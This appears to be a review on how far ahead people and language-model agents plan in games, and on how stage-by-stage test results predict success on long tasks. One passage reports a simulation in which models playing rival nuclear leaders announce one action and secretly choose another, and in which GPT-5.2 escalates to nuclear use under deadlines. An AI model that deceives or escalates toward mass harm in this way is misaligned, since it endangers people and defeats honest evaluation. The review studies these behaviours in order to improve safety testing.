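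Mantovani estimates that most players looked two to four steps ahead, counting their current move. The majority worked out how to win a prize only when it was within about 20 points. A tester who started them at 50 would therefore credit many of them with a solution they had not worked out at 10. Practice helped some players, but much less when the trap was present. In the last four races without the trap, around 40% of players made no error. This figure overstates their skill, because a player whose opponent makes no errors never gets a chance to make one.

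### A wheel with three contestants

Students who play for a few euros may not bother to think hard. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2026), in *High-stakes failures of backward induction*, analysed 10,071 rounds of a game on the American television show *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants compete for a place in a final with prizes worth tens of thousands of dollars. Three contestants take turns to spin a wheel marked in steps of 5 from 5 to 100. After their first spin, each may stop or spin once more and add the two numbers. Whoever comes closest to 100 without exceeding it wins, and hitting 100 exactly earns a bonus.

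The first contestant has to beat two others, so at the usual prize values she should stop only if her first spin reaches a threshold of 70 or 75. The second contestant, if his first spin puts him in the lead, has only one person left to beat, so his threshold should be 55 or 60. If the first contestant forgets about the third, she will play as if she were a second contestant in the lead, and will stop at 65 when she should spin again.

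When first contestants erred, they nearly always stopped too soon, while second contestants erred in both directions almost equally. Klein Teeselink and colleagues estimate that about 41% of contestants looked only one step ahead.

The second contestant's turn in each round works like a segment test. Only one opponent has yet to spin, so looking one step ahead is the same as looking to the end, and a short-sighted contestant makes the same choices as a perfect planner. A researcher who watched only second contestants would not discover that contestants' foresight is limited.

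Comparing the two positions also helps rule out other explanations. One is that contestants choose at random more often when their options are nearly equal in value. This fits the second contestants well but doesn't explain why the first ones stop too soon. Another is that contestants would rather lose to someone else's lucky spin than knock themselves out. Tenorio and Cason favoured this explanation in an earlier study with far fewer rounds. But that preference would make second contestants stop too soon as well, and Klein Teeselink and colleagues found that including it worsened their predictions for second contestants. They prefer an account that combines short foresight with random errors.

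On the show, the contestant who has won the least so far spins first, so first contestants could be somewhat weaker players. That might explain why they make more errors, but it hardly explains why so many of their errors go in the same direction.

The estimated share of short-sighted decisions fell from 65% in the earliest of four periods to 18% in the latest. The contestants were different each time, but they could have watched decades of earlier episodes. A measurement of how far ahead people look in a game may therefore go out of date as people become familiar with the game.

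### Seeing every payoff and still misjudging the future

People can plan badly even when they can see the whole problem. In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) gave people an investment decision with no opponent. In an example with invented numbers, Anna can withdraw a dollar now and receive $1.20, or leave it invested. An invested dollar is equally likely to turn out to be worth $2.00 or some low amount. Once she knows which, she can take $1.00 instead. It makes no difference to her whether the low amount is 80 cents or 20 cents, because she would take the $1.00 over either.

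About 60% of participants nevertheless invested different sums when the low amount changed, even though they did not go on to take that amount. Mistakes in the second stage were rare once Chakraborty and Kendall excluded the roughly 10% of people who often chose less money over more. Participants also learned little. Even after choosing correctly in the second stage of many problems, they failed to anticipate doing so in the first stage of the next one.

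These people would have scored nearly full marks on a segment test of the second decision, and a tester who relied on it would have expected them to invest more than they did. Chakraborty and Kendall checked this directly with simple lotteries that replaced the second decision with the result of choosing correctly. Participants invested more in the lotteries than in the matching two-stage problems, which violates truncation consistency. No other player was involved, so fairness, resentment or misjudgment of others cannot explain the violation.

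In the best-fitting model, people expect their future selves to make mistakes, and to make more of them when the options are close in value. Anna might expect to take 80 cents instead of $1.00 by mistake 40% of the time, which would cost her 8 cents on average. She might expect to take 20 cents instead of $1.00 only 15% of the time, but that would cost her 12 cents on average. So she invests less when the low amount is 20 cents. In reality she will almost never make either mistake. The fit usually improved further when Chakraborty and Kendall also allowed the model to give less weight to payoffs in later stages, although all payments arrived at the same time.

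These results conflict with several ways of modelling limited foresight. Jehiel's 1995 model assumes that players ignore everything beyond their horizon. If participants had ignored the last stage in this way, changing its payoffs would not have affected their choices. If they had averaged the best and worst payoffs, changing the odds would not have affected their choices either. Participants responded to both changes. Chakraborty and Kendall add that their problems had at most three stages, so every stage may have been within the participants' horizon. The experiment therefore doesn't refute horizon models for longer games, but it does show that players can misjudge a stage only one step ahead, even when they handle that stage well once they reach it.

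### Players who are unsure how far others look

Anna's offer may depend on how far ahead she thinks Ben can see, as well as on how far she can see herself. Suppose she understands all three rounds of the bargaining game, but Ben sees only one round ahead and treats that round as the last. When she makes her first offer, he believes he could keep the whole $2.50 in round two, so he refuses anything less. If he refuses, he will discover in round two that he has to offer her $1.25. Anna can give him $2.50 now and keep $2.50, or let him refuse and get $1.25. She therefore offers him $2.50, the same amount she would offer if she were short-sighted too.

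If she doesn't know which type of Ben she faces, her best offer depends on how likely she thinks each type is. An offer of $1.25 earns her $3.75 from a Ben who sees everything and $1.25 from one who sees only a single round. The safe offer of $2.50 is better if she thinks the short-sighted type is more likely.

*Limited Foresight Equilibrium* (Rampal, 2022) builds this uncertainty into a general model. Players differ in how many stages ahead they can see, and none knows how far the others can see. As the game proceeds, they see more of it and revise their beliefs about their opponents. Rampal shows that the model can account for experimental results in sequential bargaining and the centipede game.

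In those games, however, a player who expects a short-sighted opponent often acts like one who expects a generous opponent. *Opponent's Foresight and Optimal Choices* (Rampal, 2020) separates the two with a game in which generosity can't play a role. Two players take turns removing one, two or three items from a box of nine, and whoever removes the last item loses. The second player can always win by making each pair of moves add up to four items. Before the game starts, both players say whether they want to go first or second, and a random draw decides whose wish counts. Winning from second place earns 200 points, winning from first place earns 500, and losing earns 50. For a risk-neutral player, going first is therefore worthwhile only if the opponent has at least a one-in-three chance of making a mistake.

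Rampal gave 74 people 12 rounds of practice and then mixed them with 80 newcomers, telling everyone whether their opponent had practised. Practised players chose to go second against each other and played without mistakes. They were significantly more likely to go first when facing newcomers, although going first loses unless the opponent makes a mistake. In another experiment, practised players learned only how their opponent had just done against a computer in a similar game, and they took the risk more often against those who had lost.

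Players in both experiments made fewer mistakes as the number of items fell, as expected if they could see only a few moves ahead. Rampal's model fitted their choices better than models of random error or models in which players differ in how many rounds of "she thinks that I think" they can follow. If players only made random errors, they would have no reason to treat an opponent differently because of how he had played before.

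A departure from backward induction therefore isn't always a sign of short foresight. In this experiment, the players who gave up the certain win were the ones who understood the game best, and they gave it up because of who their opponents were. In a segment test against a flawless computer, they would have chosen to play second every time, and that result would have poorly predicted their choices against beginners.

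## How far ahead language-model agents look

Experimenters have to use people's choices, or the order in which people open numbers on a screen, to infer how far ahead they look. Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, so researchers can read which future moves a model considered. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this for the game four-in-a-row in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. In this game, two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board until one has four in a line.

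### Plans that models write down but do not use

After a tournament of 27 models, Chen and colleagues studied 9,696 reasoning texts from the 14 whose full reasoning they could obtain. They used GPT-5 to turn each text into a tree of the moves the model had considered, and the results closely matched trees that a person had drawn. On average, the models looked at most 1.78 moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and the averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. An earlier study estimated that people look four to six moves ahead in the same game, but it inferred this from their choices, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

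The models also made little use of the deeper moves they wrote down. Chen and colleagues tried to predict each model's choice with two formulas. One scores the position right after each candidate move, for example by counting each side's unfinished lines. The other scores the positions at the ends of the tree and solves it by backward induction. The short-sighted formula predicted better for every model they could fit. In the turns where only one formula was right, it was the short-sighted one 1,236 times and the far-sighted one 512 times. For human players, the far-sighted formula had predicted better.

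For three of the models, the team also deleted parts of the reasoning and had the model choose again. Deleting the final decision and everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32% to 60% of turns. When the team put back only the paragraphs on the move itself and its immediate consequences, the choice changed in 2.5% to 4.5% of turns. Restoring the deeper analysis as well lowered that share by at most 2.1 percentage points.

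Neither result is conclusive. A paragraph that names only the candidate move may still contain a verdict the model reached by looking further ahead, and restoring that verdict would restore the choice. The short-sighted formula also includes some foresight, since three opposing pieces in a line are dangerous only because of what the opponent can do next. Still, the two methods have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion.

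An agent's written plan can also misdescribe the current situation. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives two examples from models that had learned a game on a three-by-three board by trial and error. In both, the model described the board incorrectly and then chose an optimal move. One of the errors was in a plan several moves deep. A written plan is therefore poor evidence of how far ahead an agent looks. The pump buyer could write a page about how the price will affect delivery and then choose whichever price looks best today.

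### Knowing something without acting on it

Agents can also choose badly in games that need no foresight. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) divided a decision into observing what has happened, forming a belief about what is hidden, and acting on that belief. It tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B on a form of poker, a word game with a hidden impostor, and a repeated game against an opponent with a fixed strategy.

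Sobotka and colleagues measured the models' beliefs by asking them directly and by training a simple statistical tool, called a probe, to read the hidden fact from a model's internal activity. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in four of five comparisons. Its accuracy fell when an inference took more steps, and over long interactions the models' beliefs drifted from what probability theory requires.

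Having good information did not reliably make the models play well. Acting optimally on the beliefs the probe found would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games. When the researchers put the beliefs into the prompt, the models' actions followed them more closely, but payoffs did not consistently improve. A tester who asks the pump buyer to guess the supplier's lowest price may therefore learn little about how well the buyer bargains.

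The prompt for the repeated game allowed only a single letter as an answer, so the models could not reason in writing. A probe may also find information that the model cannot use. Sobotka and colleagues ran newer closed models, including reasoning models, only in the experiments that did not require access to a model's internals. They warn that short runs can miss failures that appear late, because beliefs become less coherent as play goes on.

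### The last of ten rounds

Repeated games with a known last round give a more direct test of backward induction. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used one to test Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, in sizes from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, so giving one costs the giver 0.6 and earns the group 1.6. A selfish player gives nothing in round ten and, by backward induction, nothing in any earlier round.

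The argument fails if nobody knows which round is the last. In another version, Teo told the models that the game would continue after each round with a probability of 80%, so it would last five rounds on average. Suppose all four players give everything until someone holds back, and nothing after that. While nobody holds back, each earns 32 tokens a round, or 160 on average over the game. A player who keeps her tokens in round one earns 44 in that round and 20 in each later one, or 124 on average over the game. So even a selfish player would do better to give.

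The 32-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions gave 1.8 to 3.3 more tokens when the end was uncertain, even though that game would last only half as long on average. Smaller models, and versions without that training, gave about the same in both games. When Teo told the models in one prompt that they had reached the final round, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave its usual amount at all but one randomness setting.

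Average contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds at every model size, while people in the same game gave 0.91 tokens less with each round. Teo concludes that the larger model recognises the type of game and retrieves a suitable level of cooperation, without working backwards from the last round.

The evidence about the last round is limited. The prompt printed in the paper describes a ten-round game and lists the results of two rounds, but then calls the current round the final one, so a model may have discounted that statement. The comparison of known and uncertain endings covers only the first round, so it shows that the larger model responded to the kind of ending, but not how its play would have changed as the end approached.

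Answers to a single question also gave a different impression from play in the full game. When Teo told the 32-billion model what the others would give and asked for its response, it raised its contribution by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each token the others gave, close to the human range of 0.5 to 0.7. From those answers alone, one might have expected its contributions to decline over ten rounds, as people's do.

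Teo's other game has one round and measures how many steps of "she thinks that I think" a player takes. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the one closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Fully rational players who expect the same of each other pick 0, and people average about 37. Among models with up to 14 billion parameters, larger ones mostly picked lower numbers, though the 3-billion model was an exception. The 32-billion model picked about 44.44 every time, which is two-thirds of two-thirds of 100. So the only model that distinguished between the two kinds of ending did not reason the most steps ahead in this game.

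### Larger models in the last round

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers and told them how many rounds they would play. In ten-round cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 86.9% of first rounds, stayed above 54% through round nine, and fell to 0% in round ten. Gemini 3.1 Pro also fell to 0%. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, compared with 10% to 20% for people. GPT-5 Nano cooperated less than 2.7% of the time in every round.

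Teo cites this study for the claim that frontier models defect in the last round, and suggests that backward induction may appear in models larger than 32 billion parameters. The results for Claude don't fit that account. Last-round defection also isn't new. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that the older model Mixtral defected in the last of three rounds, and quotes the reason given in its output, that no future rounds remained.

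Defecting in the last round takes no foresight, since the player only has to notice that nothing follows. It is harder to tell how far back from the end Gemini 3 Pro reasoned. In Affonso's prisoner's dilemma, players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a defector facing a cooperator gets 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Against an opponent who starts by cooperating and then copies the player's previous move, a player earns 32 points by cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the tenth and last. Defecting in round nine as well earns 30, and defecting from the start earns 14. Gemini 3 Pro often defected only in the last round, as would a player with perfect foresight who had correctly guessed the opponent's strategy. GPT-5 Nano always defected, which matches the textbook solution for two selfish planners, but a model that treats every round as a separate game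 would play the same way.

The figure for Claude is also hard to interpret. The frontier models played against fixed strategies, some of which defect often, and completed only one trial per combination of game and opponent. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after an opponent cooperated and 4.5% after one defected, so part of its decline from nearly 100% in round one may be a response to opponents who had already defected. Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may not be inclined to apply backward induction.

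A model can reason backward from the end of a game only if it knows when the game ends. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated 89% to 95% of the time through the last of 15 rounds. The first version of the paper compared this with the backward-induction solution. The second version withdrew the comparison because the prompt had shown the current round number but never the total.

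### Procedures that change an agent's foresight

The same model can look further ahead under a different procedure. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) compares two ways to make a model play a game that repeats without end. In the simpler one, the model predicts the opponent's next move and picks the best response to it, which in a prisoner's dilemma is always to defect. In the other, the model guesses the opponent's whole strategy from past play and compares plans over future rounds, so it can take into account the later losses that defecting now will cause.

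Kang proves, under assumptions about how agents learn, that the simpler procedure eventually leads to an equilibrium of the single round. It cannot generally sustain cooperation that depends on future rewards, whereas the longer-sighted procedure can support equilibria of the repeated game. Kang reports that simulations with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small model from 2026, matched these predictions in five games. An agent's foresight therefore depends partly on its harness, much as a short lesson in backward induction changed what Johnson and colleagues' bargainers offered. A segment test that omits the agent's planning procedure may make the agent look more short-sighted than it is.

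### Deadlines in simulated nuclear crises

A deadline can matter in freer interactions too. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. In each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The actions ran from surrender to full nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale where 125 marks the first nuclear threats, 450 the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 full nuclear war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions.

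Nine of the games had no stated deadline, though the program stopped them after 40 turns, and the other twelve had one. The median of GPT-5.2's highest action in each game was 175 without a deadline and 900 with one, while Claude's was about 850 in both. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The order of the winners also changed.

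| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

In one game, GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns and then, on turn 19, chose a large nuclear campaign that scored 725. The simulation sometimes replaced a choice with a more extreme one to represent accidents, and here it turned the campaign into full nuclear war. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack that turn, citing its opponent's record of not carrying out threats. Much like a tester who has watched only the early part of a run, Gemini had observed its opponent accurately, but under conditions that no longer held.

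These results don't isolate the effect of the deadline, because the crisis scenarios with a time limit also differed from the others in their stories and stakes. Payne acknowledges this, but thinks the time limit is the likelier cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. The sample is also small, with only four open-ended games between GPT-5.2 and another model. GPT-5.2 lost all four without escalating much, so being behind was not enough by itself to make it escalate sharply. Isolating the deadline's effect would require running the same scenario with and without a stated limit.

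Payne concludes that safety tests must vary the time frame as well as the scenario and the opponent. His evidence justifies that precaution, even though it doesn't show how much of the change the deadline caused.

### What a visible end does to a segment test

Suppose a tester starts the pump buyer in the delivery phase and tells it that the task ends when both sides sign. In the real job, the manufacturer will order from the same supplier every few months. An agent that behaves like Gemini 3 Pro may break a promise in the test that it would keep in the job, because the supplier has no chance to respond in the test. The two cases can have the same state and e-mails and differ only in what the agent believes will happen afterwards.

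The opposite error is to hide the end of a test when agents would know the end of the real task. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) describes a game of at most ten periods whose agents are told only that the number of periods is unknown. This is a sensible way to study an open-ended relationship, but it will miss whatever an agent does on the last day of a negotiation with a fixed closing date.

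Testers can also create an endpoint without meaning to. An instruction to "agree on a delivery date" suggests that nothing follows the agreement, and a limit of ten messages makes the tenth message the last. These cues will affect some agents more than others. GPT-5 Nano would probably defect whatever the tester said about the end, and Teo's smaller models gave about the same amount either way.

An agent that behaves differently when the ending changes is not necessarily reasoning backwards from it. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes two versions of the centipede game, one in which players who keep passing reach an equal split and one in which they reach a deadline. A first player who used backward induction would stop at once in both. An agent that passes more often in the equal-split version is responding to the ending in some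 other way, perhaps because an equal split suggests a friendly game.

Much of this evidence concerns small or older models. Teo's Qwen 2.5 models date from 2024, and the planning depths come from models released by the end of 2025. The newest large models in these experiments are those Affonso tested by April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and developers have released newer ones since. Cooperation can change a great deal between versions, so a tester has to measure each new version's response to a visible end. Among OpenAI's small models, Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3.

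## How stage success rates combine over a long task

An agent can do just as well at every stage of a long task as it does in segment tests and still fail most full runs, because a longer task has more points where it can fail. A tester needs to know how much of the failure this effect explains before looking for subtler causes, such as the agent not thinking far enough ahead.

### Multiplying the stages

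The pump buyer succeeds if it gets the specification, the price and the delivery terms right. By the chain rule of probability:

chance of success = chance of a good specification × chance of a good price after a good specification × chance of good delivery terms after both

This holds even when the stages affect one another, provided that each factor describes what happens in full runs. A tester who has run only segment tests knows instead how often the agent passes each stage from a checkpoint where the earlier stages are already complete. The product baseline multiplies these rates in place of the true factors. Peng and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes one stage 90% of the time and the next 80%, for a predicted success rate of 72%.

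The predicted success rate for the whole task falls quickly as the number of stages grows, even if the agent is as good at the last step as at the first. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each of four repairs has a 41% chance of completing all four. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot recover from an error, its chance of a perfect run drops below one half after 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, that takes 693 steps.

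A success rate that falls with task length therefore doesn't show that later work became harder, though it may have. Peng and colleagues separate two ways this can happen. The later stages may be harder in themselves, for example because they are more ambiguous or harder to check. Or the agent's earlier work may make them harder, by leaving errors in the files or filling the agent's history with clutter. ChainSWE and SWE-Milestone test for this second effect by comparing clean starts with continuous work.

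### The horizon residual

Suppose the agent that should complete all four repairs 41% of the time manages it in only 10% of full runs. Peng and colleagues measure such a gap with the horizon residual:

horizon residual = ln (predicted success rate ÷ observed success rate)

Here it is ln(0.41 ÷ 0.10), or about 1.41, so the agent succeeds about a quarter as often as the stage tests predict.

A positive residual means full runs go worse than predicted. A residual near zero means the prediction was about right, as far as the sample can show, though two errors may have cancelled out. For example, the agent may do worse in full runs because its notes are cluttered, and better because it can go back and fix mistakes.

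A negative residual means that full runs go better than predicted. Suppose the pump buyer passes each of its three phases 80% of the time, for a predicted success rate of 51%. In a full run, it sometimes learns from the supplier's price that the specification was wrong, and reopens that discussion. If it repairs half of its failures this way, it gets through each phase 90% of the time and succeeds in 73% of full runs, for a residual of −0.35. A segment test that ends with the specification misses these repairs because the agent never sees the price.

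Because the residual is a ratio, it doesn't show how large the rates are. A drop from 80% to 40% and a drop from 2% to 1% both give a residual of 0.69, but the first is a serious problem and the second may be due to a few lucky runs. Peng and colleagues therefore read the residual together with both rates. When both rates are low, the comparison has little power to distinguish between possible causes.

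If a tester can also check the stages inside full runs, she can split the residual into one term for each stage. To get a stage's term, she divides its success rate from the checkpoint by its success rate in the full runs that reached it, then takes the natural logarithm. Peng and colleagues imagine terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 for the four repairs. If the agent completes each repair 80% of the time from its checkpoint, it completes the third only 44% of the time in the full runs that reach it. The tester would investigate that repair first, but the cause may lie in an earlier stage. For example, the pump buyer might agree to a specification that passes every check, then fail to get a delivery date because only one factory makes the seal it requires.

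Peng and colleagues propose the residual in a position paper and report no measured values of their own. They found no earlier study that had carried out every step of the comparison: matched stage tests, a declared prediction, full runs and experiments on the cause.

### Where multiplication fails

The product baseline assumes that the agent must pass a fixed series of stages, with one attempt at each. Retries break this assumption. If the agent notices every failed repair and retries it once with the same 80% chance of success, its success rate per repair rises to 96%, and its chance of completing all four repairs rises from 41% to 85%. A tester who counts only first attempts would greatly underestimate the agent's chance of finishing.

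Branches also complicate the calculation. The pump buyer might choose between a local supplier and one overseas, and the later phases might be much easier with the local one. The tester has to multiply the success rates along each branch, then weight each result by how often the agent chooses that branch. She can't learn that frequency from tests of the later phases.

An agent's valid solution to one stage may also not fit the checkpoint for the next, in which case the two stages cannot follow one another. For such cases, Peng and colleagues recommend building checkpoints from the agent's own solutions or simulating how the agent moves between compatible states.

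Averages can mislead even when every task is a simple chain. Suppose an agent attempts a set of four-stage tasks, and passes every stage in half of them but only 60% of the stages in the other half. Its average success rate per stage is 80%, so multiplying the averages predicts that it will complete 41% of the tasks. It actually completes all of the easy tasks and 13% of the hard ones, or 56% overall. The residual is negative even though the agent never recovered from an error. Peng and colleagues say that testers should multiply within each task first and then average the results. This isn't possible when the data come from many different tasks with no stage tests, and the difference becomes hard to detect.

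### A constant failure rate per minute

The best-known data of this kind come from METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. METR measures or estimates how long people need to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then runs an agent on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first study in 2025, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was 15 minutes.

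Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a very simple explanation for these curves. The agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task, and any failure is final. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

success rate = 0.5 ^ (human time ÷ 50% horizon)

The 50% horizon is the agent's half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of completing a one-day task and a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

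This is the product baseline for a task made of many small, equally risky stages. The prediction is the same however a tester divides the task, so six ten-minute pieces give the same result as one hour-long piece. If the model were right, a tester could measure an agent on short pieces, work out its half-life, and predict its success on a task of any length.

The model predicts that an agent's success rate will be 80% on tasks that take humans 0.322 (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) times the half-life. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that is 19 minutes, not far from the 15 minutes METR measured. Ord also found that his curves fitted the success rates of six agents about as well as METR's did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison.

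Other results fit a constant failure rate less well. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's own study, reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate would make them about three times shorter. The gap is much larger for Claude Opus 4.5. On its older task suite, METR put that model's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. A constant failure rate would imply an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but the measured value was 27 minutes.

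Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. He had been persuaded by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

success rate = exp (−(human time ÷ scale) ^ k)

The failure rate stays constant over a task when k = 1, falls when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6. For people, k was about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task.

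A k of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. That fits METR's general finding, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it still gives an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. Ord expected this model to have a lower k than the others and was puzzled that it did not, though he notes that the data for any single model are noisy. The choice of curve matters even more when tasks require higher reliability. Hamilton's curve and METR's fit the data about equally well, but Hamilton's predicts a 99% horizon one twentieth as long.

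### Easy and hard tasks in the same curve

METR's curve compares separate tasks, and its four-hour tasks aren't continuations of its one-hour tasks. Differences in difficulty between tasks can therefore look like changes in an agent's success rate as it works through a single task.

Suppose that an agent's failure rate is constant within each task, with a half-life of 1,000 minutes on familiar tasks and 20 minutes on unfamiliar ones. The two kinds of task are equally common at every length.

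| Human time | Success on familiar tasks | Success on unfamiliar tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 99% | 50% | 74% |
| 40 minutes | 97% | 25% | 61% |
| 60 minutes | 96% | 13% | 54% |

The agent's failure rate never changes within a task, but someone who reads the averages as the course of one long run will think it falls from 26% in the first 20 minutes to 18% in the next 20 and 11% in the 20 after that. The averages fall because the agent fails most of the long unfamiliar tasks, so the long tasks on which it succeeds are nearly all familiar. Even with a constant rate within each task, the agent's 50% horizon is 83 minutes and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes, a ratio of 0.17.

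Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He raised a similar one for people, whose success declined more slowly on longer tasks than a constant failure rate implies. They succeeded on about half the tasks that take 90 minutes. At a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they still succeeded on more than 20%. People may be better at repairing their mistakes, or the curve may mix people of different abilities.

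Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if METR's type of curve puts the 80% horizon at no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon, some mixture of tasks with constant failure rates produces exactly the same curve. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, so its curve is compatible with a constant failure rate on every task. Zhao also proves that tasks with rising failure rates can produce the same curve, if they differ enough in difficulty. More data of the same kind would not settle whether the rates are constant or rising, because even a perfectly measured curve would be compatible with both.

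Tasks do seem to differ a great deal. Zhao cites a finding by Drew Nguyen and William Fithian that when METR ran an agent several times on the same task, the agent either always or never succeeded in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent. Jonas Moss found that allowing for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length changed the 80% horizon by about a factor of ten.

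### What repeated runs can show

Zhao uses repeated runs to separate the two explanations. If an agent's failure rate stays constant throughout a task, the agent is as likely to pass 20 minutes of it twice as to pass 40 minutes once, whether the task is easy or hard. So the share of 20-minute tasks on which two runs both succeed should equal the success rate on 40-minute tasks. In the example above, both are 61%. The success rate on 40-minute tasks should be higher than that share if the failure rate falls as a task goes on, and lower if it rises.

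Zhao applied this idea to METR's published results from both versions of its task suite. The data did not clearly show a falling failure rate for any model, and they suggested a rising one for the five strongest models tested on the older suite, including Claude Opus 4.5. A simpler calculation by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, also suggests a rising rate. If the failure rate were constant, the horizon at which four runs all succeed half the time would be four times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. On average across models, it was only about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter.

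The evidence for a rising rate is weaker on the newer suite. Nine of the ten strongest models showed a clear rise when Zhao used all pairs of runs, but none did when Zhao kept only the tasks on which METR had timed people. Runs that share a cause of failure, such as a faulty server, would also make the rate seem to rise. Zhao tried to avoid this by comparing runs that METR had started at different times, but this doesn't remove every shared cause. The calculation also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same among long tasks as among short ones. The paper is a preprint by a single author, who had AI assistants do much of the mathematics and then checked it, so others should repeat the analysis before anyone relies on it.

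Even if the result is correct, it could have two explanations. The agent may get worse during a task, for instance because errors pile up, or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent. Zhao proposes testing which explanation is right by running the same task at several lengths, many times each. For now, the evidence supports neither the half-life model nor the claim that agents get safer as they go on, so testers shouldn't use either to forecast results on a long task from results on short ones.

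### Lengthening a task on purpose

Testers can avoid some of the confusion between length and difficulty by building long tasks out of short ones. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called HORIZON, which lengthens tasks either by inserting necessary steps, such as another permission check, or by combining several tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms.

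In the reported tests, success usually held up for small extensions and then fell abruptly, very early on websites and later in operating systems and databases. Multiplying a constant success rate across stages doesn't produce this shape. At 80% per stage, an agent's overall success goes from 80% to 64%, 51% and 41%, losing a fifth each time. An abrupt drop suggests that the later additions are harder or that the parts interfere with one another. But the shape also depends on how the tester measures and plots task length. One extension may add a single step in one domain and three in another, and Ord points out that even steady exponential decline looks like a plateau followed by a drop when the time axis is logarithmic.

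Success rates on the robot tasks fell steeply from the start. The last column of this table shows the success rates that multiplication would predict for the GPT-5 agent if each extension added one subtask as hard as the shortest task.

| Task length | GPT-5 agent | Claude 4 agent | GPT-5 agent, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 93% | 96% | 93% |
| Second | 41% | 26% | 86% |
| Third | 26% | 11% | 79% |
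| Longest | 7% | 4% | 74% |

The gap is wide, but it's not a measured horizon residual, because Wang and colleagues did not test the added subtasks separately. A task made of four subtasks that each succeed 52% of the time would also succeed 7% of the time. The results also varied a lot. On the third level, the GPT-5 agent averaged 26% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The agents also had to write a complete plan before the robot moved, so they could not notice a dropped cube and pick it up again. The success rate might fall less for an agent that can watch and correct itself.

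For the website and operating-system tasks, Wang and colleagues started from tasks that GPT-5-mini had solved in a baseline run. This ensures the short tasks are feasible, but it doesn't show that the agent solves them every time. A task that the agent solves 80% of the time has an 80% chance of passing this check, and a tester who combines four such tasks should expect 41% success rather than 100%. Repeating the short tasks would give a more accurate baseline.

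Wang and colleagues also had a language model read the failed runs and label what went wrong. It attributed 72.5% of the failures to events during the run, such as bad plans and misread instructions, and the rest to limits of the agent, such as forgetting a constraint or making a false assumption. Its labels agreed well with those of one human expert on a sample of 40 runs. The labels can help researchers decide what to investigate, but a run with a bad plan may have failed for another reason. To learn whether the plan mattered, researchers would have to supply a better one and run the task again.

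### Partial credit inside a full run

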